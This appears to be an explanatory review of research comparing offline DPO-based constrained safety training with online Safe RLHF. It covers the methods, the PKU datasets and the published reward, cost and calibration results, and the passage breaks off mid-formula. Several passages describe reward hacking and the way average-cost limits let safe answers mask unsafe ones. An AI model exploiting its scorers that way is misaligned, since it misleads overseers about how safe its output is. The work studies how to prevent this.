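# Offline constrained preference training compared with online Safe RLHF: the experimental evidence

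## The methods being compared and the data they share

Safe RLHF trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harm in its answers under a limit. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added a separate score for harm and a penalty on it that adjusts automatically during training. A single score is not enough because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For example, a model can avoid all harm by refusing every question, but it is then useless.

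From 2024 onward, several groups proposed reaching the same goal without reinforcement learning. Their methods are offline, meaning that they train the model directly on a set of human comparisons fixed before training starts. They use variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Safe RLHF is online, meaning that it trains on responses the current model has just written. Most of the offline groups report results equal to or better than Safe RLHF's with less computation. Most of their experiments use models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and one family of datasets from Peking University. Whether the reported gains hold under a different measurement depends partly on what each method optimizes, which scoring models it relies on, and which version of Safe RLHF it was compared with.

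### Preference pairs, the reference model and the limit on harm

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a person's verdict on which response is better. The methods below interpret these verdicts through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and takes the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ to be

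P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the predicted verdicts unchanged, so scores learned from comparisons alone have no meaningful zero. This doesn't matter for helpfulness, but a limit on harm needs a fixed point to measure from.

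Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which is a pretrained language model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning on example answers. All the methods use a KL penalty to discourage the new model π from drifting far from π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π comes to favour responses that π_ref would rarely give. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Because a learned scorer is reliable only near the kind of text it was fitted to, training without the penalty would push π towards responses that the scorer overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

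With r for helpfulness and a second score c(x, y), the cost, for harm, the shared goal is to

maximize E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E(c(x, y)) ≤ C.

The averages run over prompts and the model's own responses. A response with a cost above zero counts as unsafe, and the limit C is usually zero.

This limit applies only to the average cost, so it is weaker than it may look. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter problem, in which every response to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. They replaced that requirement with a limit on the average, arguing that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible responses. Under an average limit, safe responses can offset a dangerous one. Nine cautious refusals at a cost of −5 and one dangerous answer at +40 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. Such a mix is plausible, since Liu, Zheng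 and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, selected a model whose average cost was −0.58 with a spread of 16.70. Tightening C, as Dai and colleagues did from 0 in their first round of training to −3 in the next two, limits this offsetting but doesn't prevent it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, object that even small violations can matter in critical applications, and they return to limiting the cost of every response.

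### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, a small assistant that can produce both harmful and harmless answers, to write three to six responses to each prompt. Annotators first marked each response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and a response counted as safe only if it raised no risk in any category. The categories include terrorism, child abuse and self-harm, but also adult content, controversial political topics, and unethical behaviour such as lying, so "unsafe" covers much more than dangerous instructions. The annotators then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Asking the two questions separately also increased agreement among annotators, to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety,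 compared with 62% for a single overall verdict.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Its loss comes straight from the Bradley–Terry formula: −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. The cost model needs more, because of the missing zero. Let y_w now stand for the more harmful of two responses, and let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

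−log σ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · c(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · c(x, y_l)).

The comparison term ranks the responses by harm. The other two terms use the safety labels to push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it, as if each response were also compared with an imaginary one that scores exactly zero. These extra terms are worth including because when Dai and colleagues fitted a harm score from the rankings alone, it matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, barely above chance.

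Reinforcement learning comes next, in the form of proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score each finished response, and every token carries a small KL charge. PPO estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, a quantity called the advantage, and shifts the model's probabilities accordingly, with a cap that keeps any one update from moving too far. Safe RLHF computes one advantage for reward and another for cost, and trains on

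(reward advantage − λ · cost advantage) / (1 + λ).

The multiplier λ is the weight on harm, and it changes as training goes on:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − C).

Here α is a step size, and the average cost is a moving average over recently generated responses. λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, which gives harm more weight in the next updates, and falls when the cost is below the limit, which shifts weight back to helpfulness. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. This combination of PPO with an adjustable multiplier is called PPO-Lagrangian. A fixed weight would be simpler, but Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100, and found none as good.

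Dai and colleagues' implementation of Safe RLHF adds two features to the constrained objective stated above. First, it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and also adds it to the cost. The combined objective is r − λc − (1 + λ) · β · log(π / π_ref), so the penalty for departing from the reference model grows with λ. At λ = 1, their β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.2 in the constrained objective. Second, it adds a loss that keeps the model predicting the answers in its original fine-tuning data, which they used in place of pretraining text they could not obtain. None of the offline losses below includes either feature, so differences between a Safe RLHF model and an offline one may not be due only to the choice of PPO or DPO.

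Dai and colleagues ran the whole cycle three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. The latest model wrote new responses, annotators labelled them, and new reward and cost models replaced the old ones. The previous round's model became the new reference model. Pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell from 13,687 of 31,335 in the first round to 1,973 of 33,300 in the third.

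Safe RLHF is online in two ways. PPO samples new responses at every step within a round, and annotators supply new labels only between rounds. Beaver-v1, the model that later papers most often compare against, was trained with new samples but only one round of labels.

### From the optimum to a DPO loss

The offline methods rest on a piece of algebra, which Liu and colleagues set out in full. Hold λ fixed and move the limit into the objective as a penalty. The problem is then to maximize

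E(r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λC.

The last term does not depend on the model, so it can go. Dividing the rest by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, for each prompt, of the average over the model's responses of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β.

Now define a new distribution over responses,

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z(x),

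where Z(x) adds up the numerator over all possible responses so that the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π_λ, the quantity to minimize is simply KL(π ‖ π_λ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best model for a given λ is therefore π_λ itself: take the reference model, multiply each response's probability by the exponential of its combined score divided by β, and rescale.

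Nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible text. DPO gets around this by reading the formula backwards:

r(x, y) − λc(x, y) = β log(π_λ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the model in training where π_λ stands gives the DPO loss,

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

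The loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected one, without PPO or sampling. Liu and colleagues prove that its minimum coincides with π_λ if the preferences follow r − λc and there are enough data to determine those scores. But a few tens of thousands of pairs cannot cover the space of possible responses, and the equivalence does not establish how the loss affects responses that appear in no pair.

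The loss needs pairs in which the winner has the higher r − λc, but annotators have only said which response is more helpful and which is safer. A suitable λ must also be found. One exists whenever at least one model meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). A model that refuses everything risky would normally satisfy this condition. The offline methods differ mainly in how they handle the labels and λ.

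### The offline methods

C-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, uses scoring models to create the missing preference labels. A published reward model and cost model score every response in the dataset once, giving each a reward r and a cost c. For the current λ, the response with the higher r − λc is labeled as preferred, and an ordinary DPO run trains on these labels. The new model then answers 1,000 prompts four times each, and the cost model scores the answers. If their average cost exceeds the limit, λ increases; otherwise it decreases. The procedure then relabels the responses using the new λ and runs DPO again. It returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit. In the theory, each label is drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, but the implementation always prefers the response with the higher score, so the labels don't reflect how large the difference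 in scores was.

SACPO does without combined labels. Wachi, Tran and colleagues, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. It follows that π_λ equals π_r, the best model for helpfulness alone, multiplied by exp(−λc/β) and rescaled. One can therefore run DPO on the helpfulness labels to obtain π_r, and then run it again on the harmlessness labels with π_r as the reference model and β/λ in place of β:

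−log σ((β/λ) log(π(y_s|x) / π_r(y_s|x)) − (β/λ) log(π(y_h|x) / π_r(y_h|x))),

where y_s is the safer response and y_h the more harmful one. In theory the order of the two steps makes no difference, though in practice Wachi and colleagues sometimes saw a gap. The steps can also use different datasets, and even unpaired ratings if another loss takes the place of DPO. Nothing in SACPO estimates λ. The experiments cover values of β/λ from 0.1 down to 0.01, which at β = 0.1 means λ from 1 to 10, and the user picks.

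P-SACPO is a shortcut for that choice. It trains one deliberately cautious model with a large λ, then averages its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model, in proportions of 25, 50 or 75%. This yields a range of compromises without further training. The algebra above does not cover averaging weights, so Wachi and colleagues rely on the observation that it tends to work for models derived from the same model.

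MoCAN and PeCAN settle λ before the language model trains at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the best attainable value of the penalized objective has a closed form,

D(λ) = β · E_x( log E_y( exp((r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − C)) / β) ) ),

in which the inner average runs over responses from the reference model. The right λ is the one that minimizes D. With a single limit on harm this is a search over one number on a convex curve, and it needs only a batch of reference-model responses with their scores (1,000 prompts with 128 responses each in the experiments). MoCAN then labels pairs at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities for r − λc and runs DPO once. PeCAN is for cases where no scoring models exist. It first trains a helpfulness-only and a harmlessness-only model with DPO and uses β log(π_r / π_ref),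 and its harmlessness counterpart, as the scores. The weak point is the sampling. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, Huang and colleagues found that λ came out too high, especially under strict limits. That is plausible, because an average of exponentials leans heavily on a few rare, high-scoring responses that a small sample may miss.

SafeDPO aims at the ban on unsafe responses rather than the average limit. Kim and colleagues give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. In the formula for the optimum its probability becomes zero, and in any comparison with a safe response it loses for certain. That makes scoring models unnecessary, since the safety labels alone determine what to do with each pair of helpfulness preferences:

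- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two trade places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair goes.

SafeDPO then runs DPO on the remaining pairs. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss subtracts a margin Δ inside the σ, so the model has to separate the two by more before the loss becomes small. In theory, Δ does not change the optimum, because the ideal gap is already infinite. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Unsafe responses are also ruled out only at the optimum, which a network trained for a finite time on a finite set of pairs will not reach. A cost model still classified about 3% of SafeDPO's answers as unsafe. The rule for unsafe pairs would also discard 44% of the pairs from Safe RLHF's first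 round.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) proposed PD-DPO, the most recent method for avoiding combined labels, in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. It trains a DPO model, π_r, on helpfulness alone, then uses π_r's probabilities in place of a reward model when fitting the harmlessness labels. The published loss includes π_ref, but π_ref cancels, leaving exactly the loss of SACPO's safety step. For a given λ, the two methods can therefore differ only in their settings and starting weights. PD-DPO adds an update for λ. After each training run, it estimates the average cost of the new model's responses and adjusts λ in proportion. The theoretical version gets that estimate by repeatedly asking people whether each response is safe. In their experiments, Du and colleagues tested fixed values of λ from 1 to 4 and an adaptive version that starts from the λ = 2 model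 and takes its cost estimates from a published cost model.

Four of the offline methods still sample responses from a model. C-DPO and the adaptive version of PD-DPO sample from the current model, and MoCAN and PeCAN sample from the reference model. All four use these responses only to set λ, not as training pairs, whereas Safe RLHF trains the model on the responses it samples.

### One pair under the different rules

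Suppose response A has reward 3 and cost 4, and response B has reward 1 and cost −2, so A is more helpful but only B is safe. Their combined scores are 3 − 4λ and 1 + 2λ, which are equal at λ = 1/3. A is preferred below that value and B above it. C-DPO would thus train towards A in a round with λ = 0.2 (2.2 against 1.4) and towards B in a round with λ = 0.4 (1.4 against 1.8). With MoCAN, the probability of labelling B as preferred would rise gradually with λ, from 60% at λ = 0.4 to 98% at λ = 1. SACPO trains towards A in its helpfulness step and towards B in its safety step, and λ determines how much the second step reverses the first. SafeDPO swaps the order of the pair and always trains towards B.

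Small changes in λ greatly change the optimal model. Its odds of producing A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((2 − 6λ)/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 7 at λ = 0.3 and about 1/55 at λ = 0.4.

The weighted methods take account of how unsafe a response is, but SafeDPO's yes-or-no labels carry no information about severity. If A were barely unsafe, with a cost of 0.5, the weighted preference would flip to B at λ = 0.8; if A were severely unsafe, with a cost of 40, it would flip at about 0.05. SafeDPO treats these two cases alike. If both responses were safe, with a cost of −1 for A and −5 for B, a weighted method would still favour the extra caution of B at any λ above 0.5, whereas SafeDPO would keep A, the more helpful answer. When both responses are unsafe, SafeDPO learns nothing from the pair, while the weighted methods still learn which one is less unsafe.

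### PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and BeaverTails

Most of the offline studies train on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry contains a prompt, two responses, labels showing which response is more helpful and which is safer, and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. Every offline method above can work from these fields, although C-DPO and MoCAN replace the human rankings with rankings from the scoring models.

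Safe RLHF took its annotation scheme and 14 harm categories from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group with the same kinds of label. Liu and colleagues used BeaverTails for almost everything. They fine-tuned their starting model on the whole dataset, drew 15,000 training pairs from it, took 2,000 prompts from its test set, and scored the results with models also trained on it.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a third, much larger dataset, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. People and AI systems annotated it jointly, using 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Language models wrote most of its prompts, whereas all the prompts in BeaverTails came from the internet. Ji and colleagues also count 32% fewer garbled or unclear responses in it than in BeaverTails. A claim about "PKU-SafeRLHF"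 may refer to either this dataset or the 30K one, and the two are not interchangeable.

The same group produced both the training pairs and the scoring models that several studies use for evaluation, using closely related labelling guidelines. A method that fits those labels well should therefore score well on those models, whether or not other evaluators would rate it highly.

### The published comparisons

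The table lists the main studies that compare an offline constrained method with Safe RLHF. The published scorers in it are the v1.0 reward and cost models, from the first round of Safe RLHF, and the unified models, which Dai and colleagues trained on labels from all three rounds. The v1.0 models are training scorers for C-DPO and MoCAN because they also supplied the labels those methods learned from. An outside scorer is one that played no part in training.

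| Study | Offline method | Starting model | Training data | Online baseline | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | C-DPO | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | 15,000 entries from BeaverTails | Published Beaver-v1 | v1.0 scorers |
| Wachi and colleagues, 2024 | SACPO, P-SACPO | Reproduced Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, over 30,000 entries | Published Beaver-v1, v2 and v3 | GPT-4, with separate prompts for helpfulness and safety |
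| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | MoCAN, PeCAN | Reproduced Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Published Beaver-v1 | v1.0 scorers (MoCAN only); GPT-4 Turbo |
| Du and colleagues, 2025 | PD-DPO | Reproduced Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF training set | Published Beaver-v3 | v1.0 scorers; GPT-4 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | SafeDPO | Reproduced Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned again on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Safe RLHF, retrained from the same starting model | Unified scorers; GPT-4; five human annotators; GPT-5.1 on XSTest, a test of needless refusals |

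Four of the five studies downloaded a finished Beaver model as their online baseline, so its base model, data and tuning are whatever Dai and colleagues used in 2023. The mismatch is clearest for C-DPO, which starts from Llama-2-7B, while Beaver-v1 descends from the older LLaMA-7B. Dai and colleagues expected that moving to Llama 2 could improve performance. The label "Alpaca-7B" can also refer to different base models. Dai and colleagues describe their reproduction as built on LLaMA, Du and colleagues describe theirs as built on Llama-2, and Kim and colleagues link to a version with Llama-2 in its name.

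The choice of Beaver model, by contrast, can favor Safe RLHF. Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 had extra rounds of red-teaming and labeling, so, as Wachi and colleagues point out, an offline method that trains once on the 30K set is at a disadvantage against them. Beaver-v1 is a closer match on data. Only Kim and colleagues trained Safe RLHF and their own method from the same starting model, and they tested SACPO using its published checkpoints rather than training it from that model.

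## Scores from the reward and cost models used in training

The C-DPO, MoCAN and PD-DPO papers grade their models with the v1.0 reward and cost models, which are free to download and can grade thousands of responses cheaply. C-DPO and MoCAN also use these scorers in training, and Beaver-v1 came from the same round of Safe RLHF as the two scorers.

### C-DPO and Beaver-v1

Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts at random from the BeaverTails test set. Five models answered each prompt five times, and the v1.0 scorers graded all 10,000 responses from each model. The models were Beaver-v1, two C-DPO models, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B from which C-DPO starts (SFT), and a version of SFT trained with ordinary DPO for helpfulness alone. The table gives means and standard deviations. The last column gives the estimated share of responses with costs above zero, which count as unsafe, based on a normal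 curve fitted to each model's costs.

| Model | Reward | Cost | Estimated share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 | 71% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 | 49% |

Both C-DPO models have higher reward and lower cost than their starting model. Neither beats Beaver-v1 on both scores, because Beaver-v1 has the lowest cost of the five models as well as the lowest reward. At λ = 1, C-DPO's reward is 2.51 points higher than Beaver-v1's and its cost is 2.17 points higher. At λ = 0.4, its reward is 3.87 points higher and its cost is 11.06 points higher. Beaver-v1 is better than the λ = 1 model if reducing cost by one point is worth more than about 1.2 points of reward, and better than the λ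 = 0.4 model if it is worth more than 0.35.

Liu and colleagues call the λ = 0.4 model optimal because it has the highest reward among the models whose average cost is below zero. This rule ignores how far below zero the cost is, so Beaver-v1's average cost of −11.64 does not count in its favor. Dai and colleagues also trained Beaver-v1 with a limit of zero, and it is unclear why its cost on these prompts is so far below that. Some of C-DPO's lead in reward therefore comes from having a cost closer to the limit, but probably not all of it. A straight line through the two C-DPO models reaches a reward of about 2.6 at Beaver-v1's cost, well above Beaver-v1's reward of 0.39. But nobody trained a C-DPO model with a cost that low, and each further reduction in cost could lose more reward as a model approaches refusing every prompt.

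The lead of 2.51 points is also small compared with the variation in individual scores, which is about 6 points around each model's mean. A randomly chosen response from C-DPO at λ = 1 would outscore one from Beaver-v1 only about 62% of the time. The figure is probably higher when both models answer the same prompt, since some of the variation comes from differences between prompts that affect both models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 2.51 points higher than another wins 92% of comparisons, but that rate applies to a pair of individual responses, not to a difference between model means.

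The λ = 0.4 model was trained to maximize r − 0.4c minus a KL penalty. Surprisingly, it scores lower on r − 0.4c (4.5) than both Beaver-v1 (5.0) and C-DPO at λ = 1 (6.7). It could still be the best model for its full objective, but only if the KL penalty makes up the 2.2-point gap to the λ = 1 model. With β = 0.1, the λ = 1 model's KL divergence from the reference model would have to exceed the λ = 0.4 model's by at least 22. That is possible after thousands of training steps, but the published results include no KL figures, so it is unclear from the scores alone whether DPO found the best model for each λ.

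### What the average cost hides

At λ = 0.4, C-DPO has a mean cost of −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.70. If costs are normally distributed, nearly half of its responses would have a cost above zero. Beaver-v1's mean is more than one standard deviation below zero, so about one in eight of its responses would. Both models satisfy the limit, but by this estimate C-DPO gives roughly four times as many unsafe answers as Beaver-v1.

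The real distribution is not normal. The cost model's training loss pushes safe and unsafe responses to opposite sides of zero, so its scores are more likely to form two clusters than a single peak. Many pairs of clusters would fit the published figures. For example, the mean and standard deviation would be about the same as C-DPO's if a fifth of the responses scored +33 and the rest −9, or if three-fifths scored +13 and the rest −21. The true share of unsafe responses could therefore be well above or below one half. Counting the positive scores would have settled this, but Liu and colleagues published only scatter plots. They acknowledge that the λ = 0.4 model produces more harmful responses than the λ = 1 model.

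Their sample answers illustrate the difference. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model gave advice on scouting routes and hiding the goods, while the λ = 1 model discussed permits and customs clearance. Beaver-v1 also gave smuggling advice, despite its much lower average cost. When asked to explain why men are better suited to leadership, Beaver-v1 argued that they are, while the λ = 0.4 model rejected the premise. These examples are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model's average score is a poor guide to any single answer.

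Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this problem, which they call "safety compensation", in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under an average limit did not make it safer. This is expected, because λ falls once the average is acceptable. They then replaced the cost c in the penalty with max(c, 0), so that a safe response counts as zero and can no longer offset an unsafe one. After this change, the number of unsafe responses fell during training.

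Their measure, the average of max(c, 0), also changes the comparison for C-DPO. If the costs were normally distributed, it would be about 0.6 for Beaver-v1, 1.6 for C-DPO at λ = 1 and 6.4 at λ = 0.4. The λ = 0.4 model, which wins when the limit applies to the average cost, would then score about ten times worse than Beaver-v1.

The λ = 0.4 model may not meet the average limit. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the 10,000 responses, five per prompt, are equivalent to between 2,000 and 10,000 independent ones. This puts the standard error of the mean cost between 0.17 and 0.37. At 0.37, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to just above zero. C-DPO's selection rule adds to the risk, because choosing among candidates that appear to meet the limit favours those whose cost the sample underestimated by chance.

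Safe RLHF, too, penalizes expected harm without any guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy the limit, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). That paper proposes bounding the probability of a violation. RAD, another proposal, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Both proposals address a weakness of limiting the average cost, as Safe RLHF, C-DPO, MoCAN and PD-DPO all do.

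### Other differences between C-DPO and Beaver-v1

These two models differ in several ways besides the switch from PPO to DPO. C-DPO's newer base model probably gives it an advantage, and so may its fine-tuning on BeaverTails, which exposed it to many prompts like those in the test. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on BeaverTails to obtain a model that was familiar with safety topics and could give both harmful and harmless answers.

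The comparison leaves out Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v1's starting model. Liu and colleagues write that Beaver-v1 "incurs a significant reward loss", but they compare it only with models derived from Llama 2. Without a score for Alpaca-7B, readers cannot tell whether Safe RLHF lowered the reward or Alpaca-7B's reward was already low. The change is known for C-DPO, where training at λ = 1 raised reward by 1.12 points and lowered cost by 20.10 points relative to SFT.

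Liu and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and fits small additional matrices. This saves memory but restricts how the model can change, which could favor either method in the comparison. They used a single random seed, 42, for all training and testing. With so many responses, chance in the sampling cannot explain a reward gap of 2.5 points. But a second training run might produce a different balance of reward and cost, and one seed is not enough to estimate how different.

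Training data and tuning also differ, because Beaver-v1 is a downloaded model. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and the experiment cannot separate them from the effect of the algorithm.

The same v1.0 scorers that supply C-DPO's training labels and cost estimates also grade the finished model. Liu and colleagues defend this choice as a way to keep the comparison fair and consistent. Their defence is reasonable, because Safe RLHF also optimizes learned reward and cost scores, so the overlap does not obviously favour C-DPO. If anything, PPO has more direct access to the scorers, because it receives a score for each response the model writes, whereas C-DPO learns only which of two existing responses scored higher. But even if the comparison is fair, the scores can still be a poor measure of helpfulness and harm. If the scorers overrate some kind of answer, both methods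 can learn to produce it without losing points in the evaluation.

### MoCAN's predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues used the same scorers for a narrower test of whether the trained model is as safe as the theory predicts. They trained MoCAN models at eight values of λ, starting from the reproduced Alpaca-7B. Each model answered every unique prompt in the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set twice. They measured safety as the cost score with its sign reversed and reported results as improvements over the starting model. They also expressed the safety limit as a required improvement over that model instead of a fixed threshold, so the scale does not need a meaningful zero.

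The predictions require no training. Huang and colleagues took the reference-model responses they had collected to set λ, reweighted them using the formula for the optimal model, and averaged the safety scores. They then trained the models, measured the results, and computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling.

| λ | Predicted improvement in safety | Measured improvement, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
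| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, one of them at its edge. In the other two cases, λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.90, the trained models were slightly safer than predicted. At the three largest values of λ, the interval's midpoint is 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction, so strict limits may be a little harder to reach than the theory implies, though the shortfall is within the margin of error. The intervals reflect variation among responses and would not capture differences between repeated training runs.

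This is good evidence on a disputed point. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) objects that one-shot methods such as MoCAN assume that training reaches the ideal distribution over responses, which a real neural network may be unable to represent. In this experiment, with one model, one limit and one dataset, measured safety was still close to the prediction. However, a model could match the predicted safety and still fall short of the predicted helpfulness, and Huang and colleagues do not tabulate predicted and measured helpfulness.

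Across the eight models, larger values of λ generally bring more safety and less helpfulness. The safety gains shrink as λ grows. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.50 adds about 2.8 points of safety, but raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 adds only about 0.8. At λ = 0.10, the trained model is less safe than the one it started from, because the penalty on harm is too small to offset the effect of training for helpfulness.

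Huang and colleagues plot Beaver-v1 as a single point on the same axes but do not state its scores. They claim that MoCAN achieves the best safety at any given level of helpfulness, but they base this on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, not on scores from the v1.0 models. Even a clear lead on the plot would need to be interpreted with care, because a set of eight models has more chances of a favourable result than the one downloaded Safe RLHF model. A matching series of Safe RLHF models, trained with different limits, would show whether its whole trade-off curve lies below MoCAN's.

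MoCAN's comparison is closer than C-DPO's in one respect, because both models being compared start from a version of Alpaca-7B. But like C-DPO, MoCAN used LoRA, and its evaluation used the same downloaded baseline and scored outputs with the reward and cost models used in training.

Huang and colleagues left PeCAN out of this part of the study because it does not use reward and cost models, and they evaluated it only with GPT-4 Turbo. Scores for PeCAN would have been informative for that same reason. It learns from human labels instead, so the v1.0 scorers would have been a more independent check on it than on MoCAN. Other groups later scored PeCAN.

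### PD-DPO, SACPO and Beaver-v3

Du and colleagues come closer to an independent check. The fixed-λ versions of PD-DPO learn from human preferences alone, so they could not adapt to the v1.0 scorers' errors as C-DPO and MoCAN could. The scorers are still not fully independent, because they were trained on labels closely related to those preferences.

On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, PD-DPO with λ between 2 and 4 achieved a better combination of reward and cost than SACPO and was comparable to P-SACPO. It also outperformed PeCAN, as well as SafeDPO in Du and colleagues' own run. The adaptive version, which adds less than an hour of training, did significantly better than P-SACPO. Beaver-v3 beat both the fixed-λ and adaptive versions, which Du and colleagues acknowledge and present as a trade-off between performance and memory.

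PD-DPO's win over SACPO is weak evidence that its objective is better. Its loss is the same as the loss in SACPO's safety step, so the gap must come from the choice of λ, the starting weights or training details such as the learning rate and number of epochs. Du and colleagues did not retrain SACPO with PD-DPO's settings. The near tie between PD-DPO and P-SACPO fits this reading, because P-SACPO closed the gap by averaging weights, without changing SACPO's losses.

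The gain from the adaptive version is harder to interpret because this version adjusts λ with cost estimates from the unified cost model, whose training labels include the first-round labels used to train the v1.0 scorers. The unified and v1.0 cost models are therefore likely to share some errors, so better scores from one should come with better scores from the other, whether or not people would notice an improvement.

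Beaver-v3's lead is the clearest result in favour of online training in this group of studies, and it comes from the comparison with the least overlap between training and grading. Dai and colleagues produced Beaver-v3 in the third round, using newer reward and cost models, so the v1.0 models were not its final training target either. But PPO alone may not explain the result, because Beaver-v3 also had extra rounds of red-teaming and labelling.

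The order changed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. PD-DPO and its adaptive version scored higher there than every other model, including Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues again used the v1.0 reward and cost models, so this result concerns scored helpfulness and harm, not how many answers were true. It shows that the ranking of an offline and an online model can reverse when only the prompts change.

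### From scores to human judgments

Scores from the reward and cost models used in training are the right way to test whether an optimizer reached its target. MoCAN is the best example because it predicts the score that the trained model should get. If the model misses that score, training has failed to reach its target, whatever people think of the answers. Meeting the score doesn't establish that people would agree with the reward and cost models.

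Huang and colleagues checked part of this link by comparing the scorers' predicted preference probabilities with human annotators' choices on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set. A scorer is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred about 70% of the time. The v1.0 scorers were better calibrated overall than the probabilities that PeCAN uses in their place. Huang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains PeCAN's weaker results. But the test used pairs of responses already in the dataset, so it could not show whether the scorers remain accurate on answers from a model trained to score well on them. Overrated answers should be more common in that model's output.

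A theorem in the same paper shows why this matters. Let ε be the typical error (the root mean square) in a scorer's estimate of the difference in safety between two reference-model responses. If MoCAN's ideal model meets a required margin b according to that scorer, its true improvement in safety is at least

b − (√(1/2) + √(R/2)) · ε,

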